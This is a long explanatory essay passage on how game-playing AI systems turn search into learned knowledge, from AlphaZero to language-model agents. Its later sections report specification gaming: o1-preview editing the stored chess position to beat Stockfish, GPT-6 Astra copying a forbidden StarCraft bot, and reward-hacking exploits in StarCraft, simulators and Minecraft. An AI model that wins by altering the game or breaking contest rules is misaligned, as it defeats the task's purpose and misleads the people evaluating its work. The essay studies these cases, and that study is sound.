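Today's engines get much of their knowledge from search, though both sides mostly assumed that knowledge came from people. Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes as the strongest engine, combines a fast classical search with a small neural network that scores positions. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network in Stockfish 16 learned from the scores of an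 earlier Stockfish, whose scoring formula people had written.

### The training loop

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, again without training on human games. In each position of a self-play game, the network's move probabilities guide a tree search of a few hundred simulations, and each move's share of the search's visits becomes its new probability. Silver and colleagues write that these new probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than the network's own, because the search has examined the positions that follow.

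The program then plays a move. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, describe how AlphaZero draws each of the first 30 moves at random in proportion to the visits, so that the games differ, and after that plays the most visited move. When the game ends, every position in it has a result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

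(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

where v is the network's score for the position, p its probability for each move, π the probability from the search, and the sum runs over all the moves. (The Go version adds a small penalty on large weights.) The first part is smallest when the network predicts the result correctly. The second is smallest when p equals π, and its excess over that minimum is the *KL divergence* between the two, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

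Suppose a position offers a capture and a quiet king move, and the network gives them probabilities of 98% and 2%. During 400 simulations, the search finds that the capture leads to a bad position, so it ends with 100 visits to the capture and 300 to the king move, or 25% and 75%. The KL divergence between the search's distribution and the network's is 3.4 bits. Training might eventually bring the network to 40% and 60%, where the divergence is 0.07 bits. This takes many updates because each one averages over thousands of positions.

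When a similar position comes up, the search tries the king move almost at once instead of after about 50 simulations, and it spends the saved simulations on the opponent's replies. The same 400 simulations now reach further and may find something new, which the network then learns. If the king move was a mistake, the program will lose games after playing it, and training on the result z will lower the network's scores for such positions.

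The network cannot do this by memorising positions. According to Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's chess network has 27.6 million adjustable numbers and learned from 44 million games, each containing many positions. It has to store what many positions have in common. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be read off the trained network's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts became readable at about the same stage of training, while the program's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly.

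### How strong the network is on its own

One way to measure how much a network has learned from search is to have it play without search. It can either choose the move it gives the highest probability, or score the position after each legal move and pick the move with the best score, which amounts to looking one move ahead.

| Program | Most probable move | Best score one move ahead | With tree search |
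|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not reported | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The figures are Elo ratings. The Go ratings come from Silver and colleagues, and the chess ratings come from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran. The two sets are on separate scales. AlphaGo Zero had five seconds per move, and the two chess programs had 400 simulations. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method.

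Search still adds a lot in every row. In Go it is worth 2,130 points, so the network alone would almost never win a game against the full program. But Leela's network looking one move ahead comes within about 50 points of AlphaZero with a full search. Similarly, in Go, AlphaGo Zero's network without any search is only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors. Part of the improvement comes from better network designs rather than from imitating search.

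Ruoss and colleagues tested imitation without the loop. They took 10 million human games from Lichess, an online chess site, and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the scores. To play, the transformer scored every legal move and chose the one with the highest score, without searching ahead.

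The largest version of the transformer got a tournament rating of 2,299 and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. On Lichess it reached 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The transformer sometimes failed to make progress in completely winning positions, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among its top moves there.

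Their transformer did not match Stockfish, and they think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a player much better than its teacher. AlphaZero's network instead learns from its own search, which gets stronger whenever the network does.

A network can also learn from searches that an older program has already run. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network on 500 million games that an older Leela network had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. They generated no new games. When it played the move to which it gave the highest probability, the new network was rated 2,347, a little above the largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, with about a thirtieth of the computation per move.

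### The price of a search in advance

If training can replace search during play, it should be possible to measure how much search a given amount of training replaces. Jones (2021) measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect their own two sides. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved copies at many points during training. On the 9 by 9 board, he then varied how many positions the saved networks searched per move, from 1 to 512.

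Ten times as much training computation cut the computation needed in play to reach a given strength by a factor of about 15, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Since 15 is about 10^1.2, the computation needed in play is roughly proportional to training computation to the power −1.2.

Training happens only once, but search uses compute on every move. Suppose training a program takes an amount of compute T. Training with 10T instead adds 9T and cuts the compute used in play by fourteen fifteenths, so it saves compute overall if play would otherwise have used more than about 9.6T in total. A program that will play millions of games should therefore store as much depth as it can in its network, whereas for one very important game, searching longer takes less compute.

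Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than during training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in all the positions that might arise.

The rate of exchange comes from one simple game on a small board and may not be the same in chess. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) mentions that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but that result does not confirm the rate because it concerns training alone.

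### Positions that training never reached

What a network has learned from search can beat a very long search. A *fortress* in chess is a position in which the weaker side's pieces are arranged so that the stronger side cannot break in. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, playing with one of their networks, built a fortress against Stockfish from a lost position. Their largest network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still scored the position as an easy win, and for more than 100 moves its score stayed at a level that normally means a 99% chance of winning. This is close to Berliner's horizon effect, because the stronger side's attempts to win fail however far ahead the program searches, and a search can only discover that one line of play at a time.

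Monroe and Chalmers chose this example because it makes the network look good. Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions meant to be hard for computers, including fortresses and puzzles associated with the physicist Roger Penrose. A version of AlphaZero that they trained on a reduced budget solved 3.64% of them, using a million simulations per position.

They then let the program start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without telling it the solutions, and it went on to solve 96.23% of the puzzles. When they trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the others, it solved 88.24%, so it had learned something general about positions of this kind. But when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another, it solved 11.76%. The method could evidently discover the solutions, but ordinary self-play had hardly ever led the program to such positions,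 as with the ring attack on KataGo.

Zahavy and colleagues wanted to widen the range of positions without choosing them by hand. Their version of AlphaZero is a single network that can play as ten different players, depending on an extra input. Player 0 tries only to win. The other nine also receive a reward that depends on how often their pieces stand on each square, compared with the most similar teammate. For a position with features φ, the reward is

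(1 − (d / ℓ)³) · φ · (ψ − ψ′)

where ψ and ψ′ are the average features of the player and that teammate, d is the distance between the two averages, and ℓ is a distance that the designers choose. If d is smaller than ℓ, the player earns reward for becoming more different. If d is larger, the sign changes and the reward pulls the two together. This prevents players from becoming different merely by playing badly.

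The players developed different styles. One castled later than the others, and another preferred to develop a bishop on the long diagonal. Player 0 was about 30 Elo points stronger than an ordinary AlphaZero with the same training budget. A team that used whichever player had done best in each opening was 50 points stronger, but it needed earlier games from those openings to choose. On puzzles, the ten players together found many more solutions than the team could correctly select, so the team was limited partly by its ability to judge which player was right.

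The players differed most when they searched as much as they had in training. Across 3,233 openings, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per opening with 400 simulations, the number used in training, compared with 1.26 with a single simulation and 1.65 with 100,000. Zahavy and colleagues suggest this may be because the reward for being different came from games played with 400 simulations, which may have tuned the differences to that amount of search.

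These ten styles make the system's prior more varied but not broader, because the data behind it still covers only chess. A system's dependence on search may be temporary, since training can turn moves that one program had to calculate into prior knowledge for a later one. This transfer is imperfect, as the gaps in the table show, and it works only for positions like those in the training data. A longer-lasting difference between systems is therefore which data they learned from and how many domains it covers. AlphaZero's network has learned only from chess games, whereas a language model has learned from the written results of other people's searches, in chess and in almost everything else. One language model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, solved 66.5% of the puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues set, compared with 56.1% for the most probable moves of AlphaZero's network.

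### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If a network stores discoveries, people might be able to extract them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero's network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, the long list of numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it had rejected. They looked for a direction v such that

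v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality points the other way. Of all the directions that meet the condition, they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. To avoid elementary ideas, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

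Fewer than 2% of the directions they found passed two tests. They first tested whether they could teach the concept each direction represented to a "student", an earlier version of the network that rarely chose AlphaZero's move in positions showing the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions, by reducing the KL divergence between its move probabilities and AlphaZero's, and checked whether it improved on the rest. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then discarded any concept that they could reconstruct as well from the network's activations on human games as from its activations on AlphaZero's own games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

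Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The four grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each round had 12 or 16 puzzles. Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards, and the smallest individual gain was one puzzle.

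An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who found an equally good alternative scored nothing. The first and last rounds also used different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty. Schut and colleagues showed that the student network learned more from concept positions than from random ones, but they had no comparable group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary AlphaZero positions. The players may therefore have learned what sort of move AlphaZero generally plays rather than the particular concepts. In 2023 Schut and colleagues wrote that the results showed an improvement. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write more cautiously that the results "suggest" one.

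### AlphaZero's chess ideas and the three tests

In one of the puzzles, White can develop a bishop to e3, and the grandmaster did so. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The black pawn has now moved from h7 to h6, and in one line this small weakness lets White sacrifice the queen.

Any list of legal moves contains both bishop moves, so the listing test is as easy to pass here as in Go. The ranking test gives a less dramatic result than it did for move 37. Before any teaching, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles, which Schut and colleagues had selected for difficulty. In the last round, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played another, so they had considered the move and ranked it lower.

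Schut and colleagues attribute this partly to rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, which nobody taught AlphaZero. They also point out that people play against other people. A grandmaster in a drawn position may choose a slightly worse move because a human opponent is more likely to go wrong after it, and one with an advantage may simplify the game to save energy. Some moves that differ from AlphaZero's are therefore sensible in games between people, and shouldn't count as failures to find the better move.

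The grandmasters did well at recognizing AlphaZero's ideas, though they had its calculations in front of them to explain the moves. The one who had played the bishop straight to e3 called AlphaZero's version clever and explained correctly what the pawn on h6 changed. Zahavy and colleagues cite research showing that professionals changed their style after AlphaZero's games against Stockfish were published, which suggests that players could also use some of its ideas in their own games.

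Understanding one example did not always help with the next. In a puzzle about playing for space instead of winning back a lost pawn, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before any teaching, and called the calculations convincing after seeing them. In the final round, the same concept called for another quiet pawn move, which the grandmaster considered but rejected because Black could reply by keeping the extra material.

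## Language-model agents asked to win at chess and StarCraft

AlphaZero and a language-model agent can be given the same goal, such as winning a game of chess, but they have different means of reaching it. AlphaZero can only output chess moves. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, usually on a computer where it can run programs and change files. Chess is a tiny part of what it learned in pretraining, and it plays worse than a specialised program, but it can do many other things.

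### How well language models play chess and Go

General language models now play respectable chess. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models each play 32 games against eight chess engines and converted the results to Lichess's rating scale. With high reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2,201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2,071. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2,730, and the median FIDE Master, two titles lower, is rated 2,470. A rating from 32 games can easily be off by a hundred points, but the gap to the grandmasters is too large to be luck. Both companies have since released newer models.

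The three researchers also built QUEEN, a model that plays well and explains its moves. It joins a Leela Chess Zero network, which is very strong even without search, to a small general language model with almost no knowledge of chess. New connecting layers pass the chess network's internal activity to the language model while it writes. The researchers trained these layers on questions whose answers a program could check, starting with where the pieces stand and ending with what would be possible after up to eight more moves.

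QUEEN then improved in rounds that resemble AlphaZero's training loop, with written analysis in place of visit counts. For each of about 400,000 positions, QUEEN proposed three moves and wrote an explanation of the position after each one. A second language model merged these into one explanation of the original position, including why one move was best and what was wrong with the others. The researchers discarded a merged explanation if Stockfish rated its line of play below QUEEN's first attempt, and trained QUEEN on the rest. Seven rounds raised its rating from 1,782 to 2,697, close to the median grandmaster.

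Very little of that strength came from the breadth of the language model. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the chess network with a written list of pieces and squares, the model avoided a serious mistake on its first move in only 9.7% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the full version at the same early stage. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the model's first examples of good explanations, but they weren't essential. A version that learned instead from templates based on Stockfish's old scoring formula was stronger at all four stages compared.

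QUEEN's explanations were weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored them 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and its own explanations 3.61. Having a model grade its own work is not ideal, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that invented patterns can carry over from one training round to the next.

In Go, general models did much worse. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested them on 1,000 positions and counted a move as correct if KataGo had listed it among its candidates. The general models dated from early 2025, and the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 34.3%. A version of KataGo that imitates a beginner got 67.4%. The paper's own model, LoGos, got 88.6%, slightly above the version of KataGo that imitates top amateurs and professionals (87.8%). The paper describes LoGos as comparable to professional players, but the test is lenient, since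 even the beginner version got about two-thirds of the positions right.

LoGos is a general language model that learned from 10 million Go positions annotated by KataGo. A template turned each annotation into a few sentences that compared possible moves and picked one. Ma and colleagues mixed these sentences with worked solutions in mathematics and programming. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing moves that KataGo rated highly.

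Without the Go data, reinforcement learning applied directly to general models improved them but never brought them up to the imitation beginner's score, probably because a reward can only strengthen good moves that a model already tries now and then. A model trained on the Go data with the sentences removed, so that it learned only which move to play, stayed below 50%. Reasoning in words therefore seems to have helped the general model, but only once the Go knowledge came in a form that it could reason about.

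Strong amateurs checked 226 of LoGos's answers and judged 218 of the moves correct, but only 121 of those came with a correct explanation. Both LoGos and QUEEN learned under a conventional engine's supervision, so neither is likely to find a strategy that the engine would not have found. So far, broad prior knowledge has helped language models describe good moves more than discover them.

### Palisade's chess experiment

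Early in 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI agents, told several language models to win a game of chess against Stockfish. Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) calls the task seemingly impossible, because Stockfish is much stronger than any human or any model in the study. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,200 points below an opponent should score about one point in a thousand games. The models worked as agents on the computer running the game, and before each move they could reason in a scratchpad that the researchers could read.

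Some of the models edited the game's stored position to show Stockfish losing, instead of playing better moves. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, also used Stockfish itself for help. In results Palisade released in February 2025, o1-preview tried to bypass the game in 37% of its runs and won that way in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. No other model in the study tried without a hint from the researchers.

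In one losing game, o1-preview wrote in its scratchpad that the task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". That is a literally correct reading of the instruction, which is the best reason to doubt that the study shows a disposition to cheat. A person given the same instruction and the same access to the machine might wonder whether the task was a computer security puzzle. The researchers had set a goal that no model could reach by playing, left the game record accessible, and not forbidden changing it.

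Most people who are asked to win at chess assume they have to follow the rules. Apparently, so did o1-preview in most of its runs and the other models in nearly all of theirs. Ordinary work also commonly involves goals that are out of reach and shortcuts that nobody thought to forbid, so an agent that behaves well only when every shortcut is explicitly forbidden would be hard to use.

Whoever is right about the blame, the instruction to win could mean winning by playing chess or winning by any means, including manipulating the computer running the game. Designers of a chess program don't need to worry about the second reading, but o1-preview knew enough about both chess and computers to act on either.

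### The copied StarCraft bot

A case from October 2026, involving *StarCraft: Brood War*, depends less on the wording of an instruction. In this 1998 strategy game, players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. Programmers have written bots for it and entered them in tournaments for many years.

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model writes a StarCraft bot instead of playing the game itself. Each model has an hour to write the bot in C++, with tools for compiling it, playing practice games against graded tiers of opponents, and reading a summary of a finished game. The top tier contains only Stardust, a bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020. McPheeters set the scale so that Stardust scores 100.

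In a related event called Hillclimb, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had to improve their bots until they could beat one tier after another. The models could practise against established bots, but the rules forbade them to read those bots' source code, according to Bauer's *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*. Astra got stuck against the second-highest tier, according to McPheeters, quoted in Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft*. It then downloaded a copy of Stardust, an existing bot. Press accounts differ on whether Astra entered Stardust in place of its own bot or added Stardust's code to its own bot.

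Kotzer (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* that McPheeters restored Astra's code to an earlier version so that it would not be "contaminated", and let the model continue. Within hours, McPheeters said that Astra's own bot could beat top-tier opponents. Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) adds that only one human-made bot, Pluto, was left to beat. Astra could therefore still improve by legitimate means, unlike the models facing Stockfish.

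The public accounts rest mainly on short posts by McPheeters and by Rod Breslau, a journalist who was watching. Both described Astra as frustrated, which fits the losing streak but does not explain the download. Astra may have been following a common programming habit learned from its training on software development. Programmers who need a component routinely look for a good open-source program and reuse it. This is good practice in most programming work, but it defeats the purpose of a contest over who can write the best bot. If Bauer is right about the rule, Astra broke an explicit prohibition, though the reports don't establish how prominently the rule appeared in its instructions. The incident was one of several in 2026 in which agents went beyond what their testers had intended.

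Nielsen had already dealt with people doing much the same thing. The code for his bot *Stardust* is public, but its licence does not allow anyone to enter modified copies in StarCraft AI competitions without his written consent. His reason, quoted by Bauer, is that barely altered copies of his previous bot, Locutus, had flooded the tournaments in 2018. Locutus is now one of the two bots in the second-highest practice tier of McPheeters's benchmark.

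Inside the game, Astra's bots are still well behind those of the best human programmers. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), an update to the benchmark, ranks Astra first among the language models, but Astra's bots won only 7% of their games against three leading bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. Each model again had only an hour. The number of practice games a model played against the strongest opponents was the best predictor of its score. Playing these games is a form of search, since each game evaluates a candidate program. Better models may also be quicker at arranging practice games, so the correlation does not prove that the extra practice raised their scores.

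### AlphaStar stayed inside the game

DeepMind's AlphaStar played the sequel, *StarCraft II*, by giving orders to its units directly. In 2019 it reached the Grandmaster rank and was above 99.8% of ranked human players. The game allowed all of its unusual tactics. In exhibition matches against professionals early that year, for example, it trained more workers than players normally considered efficient. Professionals could see a point in this, since spare workers let a player absorb raids on the economy and expand sooner.

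Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar depended on human games throughout training. It first learned to imitate players from about 971,000 recorded games, and the resulting network was better than about 84% of ranked players. It then trained by reinforcement learning in a league of many agents, some of which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. During this stage, a penalty based on KL divergence kept the agent's choices close to those of the imitation network, and the agent earned rewards for following openings taken from human games.

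DeepMind's researchers tested how much this mattered by removing parts of the system in a smaller experiment, with one of the game's three races on one map. An agent that learned with no human data ended up far weaker than the full version, probably because an unusual plan in StarCraft pays off only after thousands of small actions. The probabilities of those actions multiply, so an agent rarely completes such a plan by chance. An agent that builds a new type of unit but handles it badly loses the game, so training makes it less likely to build that unit again, even if the unit would be excellent when handled well. Learning from human games helped AlphaStar avoid many of these problems. Self-play then improved on what it had learned, as it had in the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

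AlphaStar and Astra both benefited, or tried to benefit, from the work of human players and programmers. AlphaStar's designers chose its human data and limited its output to moves in the game. Astra found Nielsen's program without being given it, because it could use a computer and had prior knowledge of the game, the software around it, and how programmers share and obtain that software.

### Which expert was surprised

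The result of the listing test depends heavily on who writes the list. A grandmaster asked how a program might beat Stockfish would probably talk about fortresses and closed positions, and would not mention the file that stores the board. A system administrator given a description of the set-up would quickly think of the file. In the StarCraft case, the people closest to the contest had already listed the strategy. Nielsen had written a licence condition against it, and according to Bauer, the organiser also had a rule against it.

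The ranking test needs forecasts made before the event, and neither case has any. How often a model uses a strategy across its own runs is still informative. If o1-preview tries to get around the game in 37% of its runs, that strategy has a surprisal of 1.4 bits, and an observer would expect to see it within about three runs. The trick with the chess record may have seemed very unlikely to a chess player, but it was quite likely for the model, whereas even AlphaGo's own prior gave move 37 a low probability.

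These agents did some searching. Both o1-preview in its losing game and Astra in the tournament turned to the other strategy after the ordinary one had gone badly. Each failure was evidence against playing on, which made the alternatives more attractive by comparison. A tester who watches only the first few moves, or who gives the agent an opponent it can beat, may therefore see nothing odd and underestimate how likely the strategy is. Palisade chose an opponent that no model could beat, which made the behaviour easier to find but makes the 37% a poor guide to how the same model would behave on tasks it can do.

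Whether an expert would recognise either strategy depends on whether they can see how the agent worked as well as the result. Anyone who saw the altered chess file, or compared the two StarCraft programs, would know at once what had happened and why it worked. Spectators who saw only the StarCraft games would have seen a strong bot winning in an ordinary way, since Stardust's tactics are familiar to anyone who follows these tournaments. The final position on an altered chessboard might look strange to a player, but a program that checks only for a win would accept it.

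Broad knowledge may give a system new strategies. The chess case offers some support, because the agent combined a goal from one field with a method from another, which no chess program could have done. In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of fields an agent knows. With 100 fields, a plan that borrows two steps can draw on 10,000 ordered pairs, and no single observer knows enough to check them all.

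The opposite reading is that a system with broad knowledge only reuses methods that some specialist already knows. People have been editing saved games for about as long as games have had save files, and competitors were submitting copies of Locutus eight years before Astra downloaded Stardust. A chess player, a programmer and a tournament organiser together would probably have listed both strategies in an afternoon. On this view, observers failed to predict the strategies because they asked the wrong expert, and the remedy is to consult more experts.

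The second reading fits these two cases better, since nothing in either would have been new to the relevant specialist. To show that breadth does more than this, an agent would have to combine fields in a way that surprised experts in all of them. But it is hard to know which experts to ask, because nobody would invite a systems administrator to a chess match without already suspecting that the computer matters more than the board. Even the right list of experts is not enough by itself. Nielsen and McPheeters both had rules that covered what Astra did, but Astra could still download the code because, as Clubic points out, it must have had network access.

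## Loopholes found by search, with and without prior knowledge

A system can leave the domain its designers had in mind without broad knowledge. The agents that edited a chess position and downloaded a rival's StarCraft bot knew a lot about computers, but systems that started with no knowledge and improved only by trial and error were doing much the same thing more than twenty years earlier. These early systems show how far search gets without prior knowledge, and two later experiments, in Minecraft and NetHack, show what changes when researchers add it.

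### The oscillator that became a radio

An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are awkward to build into chips. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, describe how Layzell tried to build an oscillator that ran at 25,000 cycles a second without any capacitors. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of designs, combines parts of the best ones into new designs, and repeats. Each design specified the switch settings on a board that could connect ten transistors in any arrangement. A computer set the switches in under a millisecond and measured what the real circuit did.

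Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the algorithm nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of any output, even noise. The score was

a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the average strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_target the 25 kHz he wanted, and k a constant of the measuring equipment. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency equals 1 for a perfectly steady signal. The measurements were 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, so each circuit had to look steady for only 2 milliseconds, which is about 50 cycles at the target frequency. A signal of 60 Hz or less earned only a, because British mains electricity hums at 50 Hz and Layzell did not want to reward a circuit for picking that up.

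Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency was unstable. They were amplifying radio waves from the PCs in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the radio signal stayed steady just long enough for the circuits to score well.

Layzell had assumed that a signal that held steady for 2 milliseconds would stay steady, and that only the mains and the parts on the board could affect the output. He had considered stray signals and excluded one, but missed another. Other circuits depended on laboratory equipment in stranger ways. Some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope, because it gave them a path to earth. Some stopped oscillating when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

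Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which signals a simulated circuit can respond to. They are right about the radio, since nobody simulating ten transistors would include the computer on the next desk. But simulators are also programs, and they have effects that their programmers did not anticipate.

### Loopholes in simulators

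The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in *StarCraft II* in which a separate RL agent controls each soldier. Dharna and colleagues publish an account by Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers behind the challenge. In the first experiments, the reward kept rising, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the soldiers running out of the area where the agents could control them. Outside that area, the game's built-in computer player took over, and it was quite good at winning battles.

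The designers had assumed that an army could win only through the agents' own commands. Like GPT-6 Astra, the StarCraft agents got an existing bot to fight for them, but they had no prior knowledge of such programs. An untrained agent will sometimes wander off the edge of the map by accident, and once that led to wins, reinforcement learning made it more common.

The agents also found a loophole within the rules of the game. In one version they earned reward for damaging the enemy, and one of the game's three races has shields that recover over time. The agents learned to let the enemy's shields recover so they could damage them again.

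Flaws in a simulator's physics can be loopholes too. OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. At first the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, because the playground had no edge. After the researchers added an edge, the hiders learned to push ramps through it at a particular angle, which left the seekers without ramps. The seekers learned to climb onto boxes and ride them to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

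Sometimes the simulator is a neural network. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to compress the images of the video game *Doom* and another to predict what would come next. They then trained a small controller entirely inside these predictions, to avoid the computation of running the real game. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing and extinguished fireballs as they formed. Neither is possible in the real game.

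Ha and Schmidhuber's system assumed a model that predicted recorded games well would also predict the results of the controller's actions. But a controller that searches for high scores tends to find situations where the model's errors raise its score, as happens with a faulty evaluator. The controller also received the model's internal state, like a player who can read the game's memory.

In another account in the same collection, researchers wanted to find as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid robot to move forward. They classified the gaits by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and thought a share of zero was impossible. After they removed a rule that ended each trial when the robot's body dropped too low, the robot fell over at once and learned to slide along on its hips, with both feet off the ground almost all the time.

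### The tokamak's coils

An unexpected strategy can also use only the controls that the designers provided. A tokamak is an experimental fusion machine that uses magnetic coils to confine a very hot gas called a plasma. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that a single neural network had learned in simulation to control the 19 coils of a real tokamak. Engineers usually use separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. The network also used coils that engineers avoid.

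Here the engineers' assumption about which coils were worth using was wrong. The network could control every coil from the start, so this case is closer to move 37 than to the radio. But it is harder than in Go to tell whether such a choice is good. Engineers may avoid a coil for reasons that a simulator leaves out, such as wear, and then a high score in simulation is a poor reason to use it.

### Minecraft with and without human play

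Agents that started out behaving almost at random could find all of these loopholes. In Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools, random behaviour achieves very little. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) had their agents play with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second, the way people do. Chopping a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even for a player already facing the tree. They estimated the chance of a random player doing this at (1/2)^60, which is about one in 10^18, or 60 bits, compared with 13.3 bits for move 37.

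To supply a prior, Baker and colleagues collected about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so they paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their actions. They trained a network on these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it, then used it to label the internet videos. They trained a second network to imitate the labelled play and call it their foundation model, a term for a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. Its prior covers a single game, as AlphaGo's does.

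Agents were then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a proficient player more than 20. They earned reward for each item needed along the way, and training lasted about 1.3 million games.

| Starting point | Average reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Almost none | Never reliably collected logs |
| Foundation model | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
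| Foundation model with extra training on early play | 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

The last agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57% and 15% of games, respectively, but they made the diamond pickaxe itself more often than the agent did, in 12% of games.

As with AlphaStar, a penalty based on KL divergence kept the agent close to the human prior during reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 games. Baker and colleagues think the agent forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe while it was still learning to chop logs, before it had received any reward for making one.

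The loophole was in the reward for crafting. According to Dharna and colleagues, a player who clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment will see the item appear without having made it. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it. The agent that started from the foundation model learned this trick and was rewarded for a crafting table that it couldn't use to make tools.

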